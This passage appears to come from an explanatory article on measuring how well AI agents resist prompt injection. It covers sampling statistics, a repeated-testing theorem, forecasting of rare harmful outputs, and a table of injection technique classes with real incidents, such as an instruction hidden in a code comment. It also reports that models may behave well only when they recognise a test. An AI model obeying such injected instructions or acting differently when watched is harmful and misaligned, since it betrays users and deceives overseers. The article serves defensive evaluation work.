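A fixed list of types can also hide new ones. *SoK*, the paper on PIAtlas (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), puts any injection that matches no other class under "instruction manipulation", so a new type of attack may get an existing label. To get a useful Good-Turing estimate, an evaluator should ask the labellers to set aside attacks that fit the existing types badly.

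### When the sample stops being representative

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that future attacks come from the distribution that produced the sample. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption, as people did in Go when they copied the published ring trap. In the example, 4% of attacks are of unseen types as long as attackers keep choosing as before. An attacker who learns that the defender has blocked every type in the sample will use only unseen types, which raises the share for that attacker to 100%. In the AutoPI paper, Damianakis and Psounis make the same objection to fixed test sets, which measure robustness to a "frozen distribution".

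The agent may also behave differently in testing and in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If the agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, a thousand trials without a failure are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

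### When repeated testing covers every attack

A defender who repairs each weakness can hope to do more than estimate how many remain. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that testing and repair eventually stop every attack on a finite list, under three assumptions:

- Persistent discovery: in every round, testers have at least a probability ε of finding each attack that still works, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
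- Effective repair: the defender stops every attack that testers find before the next round.
- Retained repair: later updates never make a stopped attack work again.

Under these assumptions, a given attack survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. If the list contains N attacks, the probability that any of them survives is at most N times as large. To bring this below an acceptable risk δ, it is enough to run

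t = ln(N/δ)/ε rounds.

With 1,000 attacks, each with a 1% chance of discovery per round, 991 rounds give 95% confidence that the defence covers them all. A million attacks would take only 1,682 rounds, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of N. But if the chance of discovery is 0.1%, 1,000 attacks take 9,904 rounds. For a single attack, the formula reduces to about 3/ε, which is the rule of three rearranged.

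The value of ε is hard to estimate because it must hold for the attack that is hardest to find, and testers have no discovery record for an attack they have never found. An estimate based on past discoveries would be too high, because the easy attacks turn up first. If the testing method can never produce a particular attack, ε is zero and no number of rounds is enough. A long spell without new discoveries is therefore evidence of full coverage only if the evaluator has some other reason to believe that the method can reach every attack.

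Repairs that sometimes fail weaken the theorem's conclusion less than repairs that later stop working. If each repair works half the time and failed repairs do no harm, the effective discovery rate drops from 1% to 0.5%, and the defender needs 1,981 rounds. But if repairs always work at first and each stopped attack then has a 0.1% chance per round of working again, perhaps because further training has weakened an earlier safeguard, the number of working attacks levels off at about 91 of the 1,000, however long testing continues.

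To check retention, Majumdar and Chavan suggest a growing collection of past attacks that every update must block, along with harmless requests that it must allow. Without the harmless requests, a filter that blocked everything would pass. If the agent's responses are partly random, blocking an attack once is weak evidence that it has been fixed. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 retests without a failure to show that the attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time.

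Repairs that stop whole families of attacks can greatly reduce the number of testing rounds needed. Suppose each round tests one of 1,000 attacks, chosen at random. If each repair stops only the attack that testers found, stopping all of them takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks form 50 families of 20 and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 225 rounds.

### A growing attack surface

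New tools, longer conversations and larger documents all make new attacks possible. The theorem then guarantees only that the defender eventually stops each attack, provided testers have some fixed chance per round of finding it once it becomes possible. There may never be a time when the defence covers all possible attacks.

Suppose ten new attacks become possible in each round, and testers have a 1% chance per round of finding each working attack. The number of working attacks settles at around 1,000, where testers find about ten per round, as many as are added. Each attack works for only 100 rounds on average, but an attacker needs just one that works at the time.

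Attacks may also become harder to find over time. If the chance of finding an attack in round t is 1/t, testers will eventually find it, because the sum of these chances grows without limit. If the chance is 1/t² from the second round onwards, there is a 50% probability that they never will. Testers who keep using a method but give it less and less time may therefore never find some attacks.

Majumdar and Chavan count real incidents as one way of discovering attacks, alongside automated tests and human red teams. But an incident reveals an attack only after the attack has succeeded, so the guarantee does not cover the first harm the attack causes.

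### Forecasting failures in larger samples

Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap by getting more information from queries that produced no failure. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that drew a safe answer in the test might draw a harmful one if repeated 10,000 times.

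The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the rarer, riskier queries that a larger sample would contain.

The line implies that, for the riskiest queries, the logarithm of p moves towards zero by the same factor each time the sample grows tenfold. In this made-up example, the power of ten shrinks by a third at each step:

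| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

An evaluator who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no failures, and could have reported only that the failure rate was below 0.3%. With the elicitation probabilities, the evaluator can see how fast the risk from the worst query is rising. Even if each of 100,000 queries has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

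Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the worse error for safety, and the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries.

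Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts were also used to choose between a cheap and an expensive attacking model on a fixed budget. They picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the choice changed the highest elicitation probability more than a hundredfold. An evaluator could use the forecasts to decide which attacker to drop from a large test, but only when the forecasts for the two attackers differ widely.

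Like the rule of three, the method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues do not model attackers who adapt, and their largest test covered a thousandfold increase in queries, far less than the increase from a typical evaluation to billions of queries. Each forecast also rests on ten test queries, so it can vary considerably between samples. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, when real queries can be used to check whether the distribution has changed.

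### The techniques attackers use

Evidence about actual attackers is scattered. Damianakis and Psounis combined 20 public datasets of prompt injections and compared two parts of the collection. One consists of 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks. The other is a random sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant. They also classified thirteen incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026. Attacks can belong to several classes:

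| Class of technique | Benchmarks | Competition | Incidents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation: gives or overrides commands | 99% | 99% | 13 |
| Structural spoofing: imitates the format of a trusted source | 35% | 76% | 5 |
| Obfuscation: encodes, rewords or disguises the text | 5% | 69% | 1 |
| Social engineering: gives a reason to comply | 29% | 67% | 2 |
| Scenario framing: assigns a role or an imaginary situation | 14% | 4% | 2 |
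| Output coercion: dictates the form of the reply | 8% | 12% | 2 |

Competitors disguised their text far more often than benchmark designers did, and they had good reason to, since they faced filters that looked for suspicious instructions. A defence tested only on the benchmark mixture would face few disguised attacks. The best-known agent benchmarks are even narrower, each covering two to four of the six classes.

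Part of the gap comes from how the benchmarks were pooled. One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates, and almost none of its templates use social engineering or obfuscation. Without ASB, the share of benchmark templates that use social engineering rises from 29% to about half, much closer to the competition's 67%. The difference in obfuscation remains large, at about 9% in the benchmarks and 69% in the competition.

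The incidents do not match the competition either. Only one of the thirteen used obfuscation, or two if documented variants count. If the true share were 69%, a random sample of thirteen would contain at most one such case less than once in 100,000 samples. In one incident, researchers got GitHub's coding assistant to run an attacker's code by putting a plain instruction in a source-code comment. Damianakis and Psounis observe that in many incidents the decisive trick was how the text reached the model, such as through a hidden comment on a web page. Their classes deliberately leave out the delivery method, so an evaluator who took weights only from the technique counts would miss it.

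Thirteen incidents are also too few to rule much out. A technique that appears in none of them could still occur in up to about 21% of similar incidents, with 95% confidence.

Larger surveys measure different things. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would meet one roughly every 100 days. They also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026, so even an accurate count soon goes out of date.

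### What the records leave out

Competitors pursue whatever the organisers reward, against the target the organisers chose. They can usually retry after a failure with little consequence, whereas a real attacker risks detection with every attempt. They may also submit many versions of the same idea, which inflates its share. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another competition achieved their goal, so the table mostly shows what people tried and provides little evidence of what worked.

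Incident reports over-represent attacks that someone noticed, understood and chose to publish. Damianakis and Psounis describe their thirteen incidents as biased towards systems connected to tools. Some of the largest collections of attacks are private, including over 40 million submissions to Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Beyond prompt injection, Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

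Logs from a live system contain only the attacks that the system detected. Suppose the log for the running example contains 90 encounters with X and 10 with Y. If the log were complete, p would be 0.9 and A would be the best policy, with an expected score of 3.6. But if the system detects 90% of encounters with X and only 10% of those with Y, the agent met each opponent 100 times. Then p is 0.5, and A averages 2 while D averages 2.5.

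If the evaluator knows only that the detection rate for Y is between 10% and 100%, p could be anywhere from 0.5 to about 0.91. Every value in that range is a plausible mixture, so the evaluator can't yet discard A or D. The evaluator can narrow the range by planting harmless test attacks in the traffic and counting how many appear in the log, but this works only for types of attack that people already know how to build.

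An empty log may also mean that attacking was not worth the effort. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan model an attacker who sees the defence and then decides how much effort to put into searching for a weakness. With their illustrative numbers, the existing defence deters the attacker completely when a unit of effort costs 4. If the cost falls to 1 and the defender does not respond, the attacker succeeds half the time. A log from when the cost was 4 would contain no attacks, even though the weakness already existed.

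### Using field data as weights

Despite these gaps, weights based on field data are better for computing an average than equal weights if the data come from a similar agent and the evaluator accounts for detection. An attack type that makes up at most a share w of encounters can change a policy's average score by at most w times the range of possible scores. In the running example, scores range from 0 to 4, so a type that makes up at most 0.3% of encounters can change the average by at most 0.012. An evaluator can usually leave such a type out of the average.

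The same share can matter much more when the damage is severe. Suppose 90% of recorded attacks are of a common type that succeeds 1% of the time and costs $100 per success. This type adds 90 cents to the expected loss per attack. Another type succeeds 20% of the time and costs $1 million per success, but does not appear among the 1,000 attacks on record. By the rule of three, its share could be as high as 0.3%, which would add $600 to the expected loss per attack. Lowering this limit to $1 would take about 600,000 recorded attacks with none of this type.

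The evaluator should therefore keep the severe type in the test and use the upper limit on its share, here 0.3%, as its weight in a cautious estimate of the loss. A worst-case comparison does not use the weight, so no record of past frequency can justify removing the type. The evaluator should also replace the upper limit if the attack becomes public, cheaper or more profitable, because attackers then have a new reason to use it.
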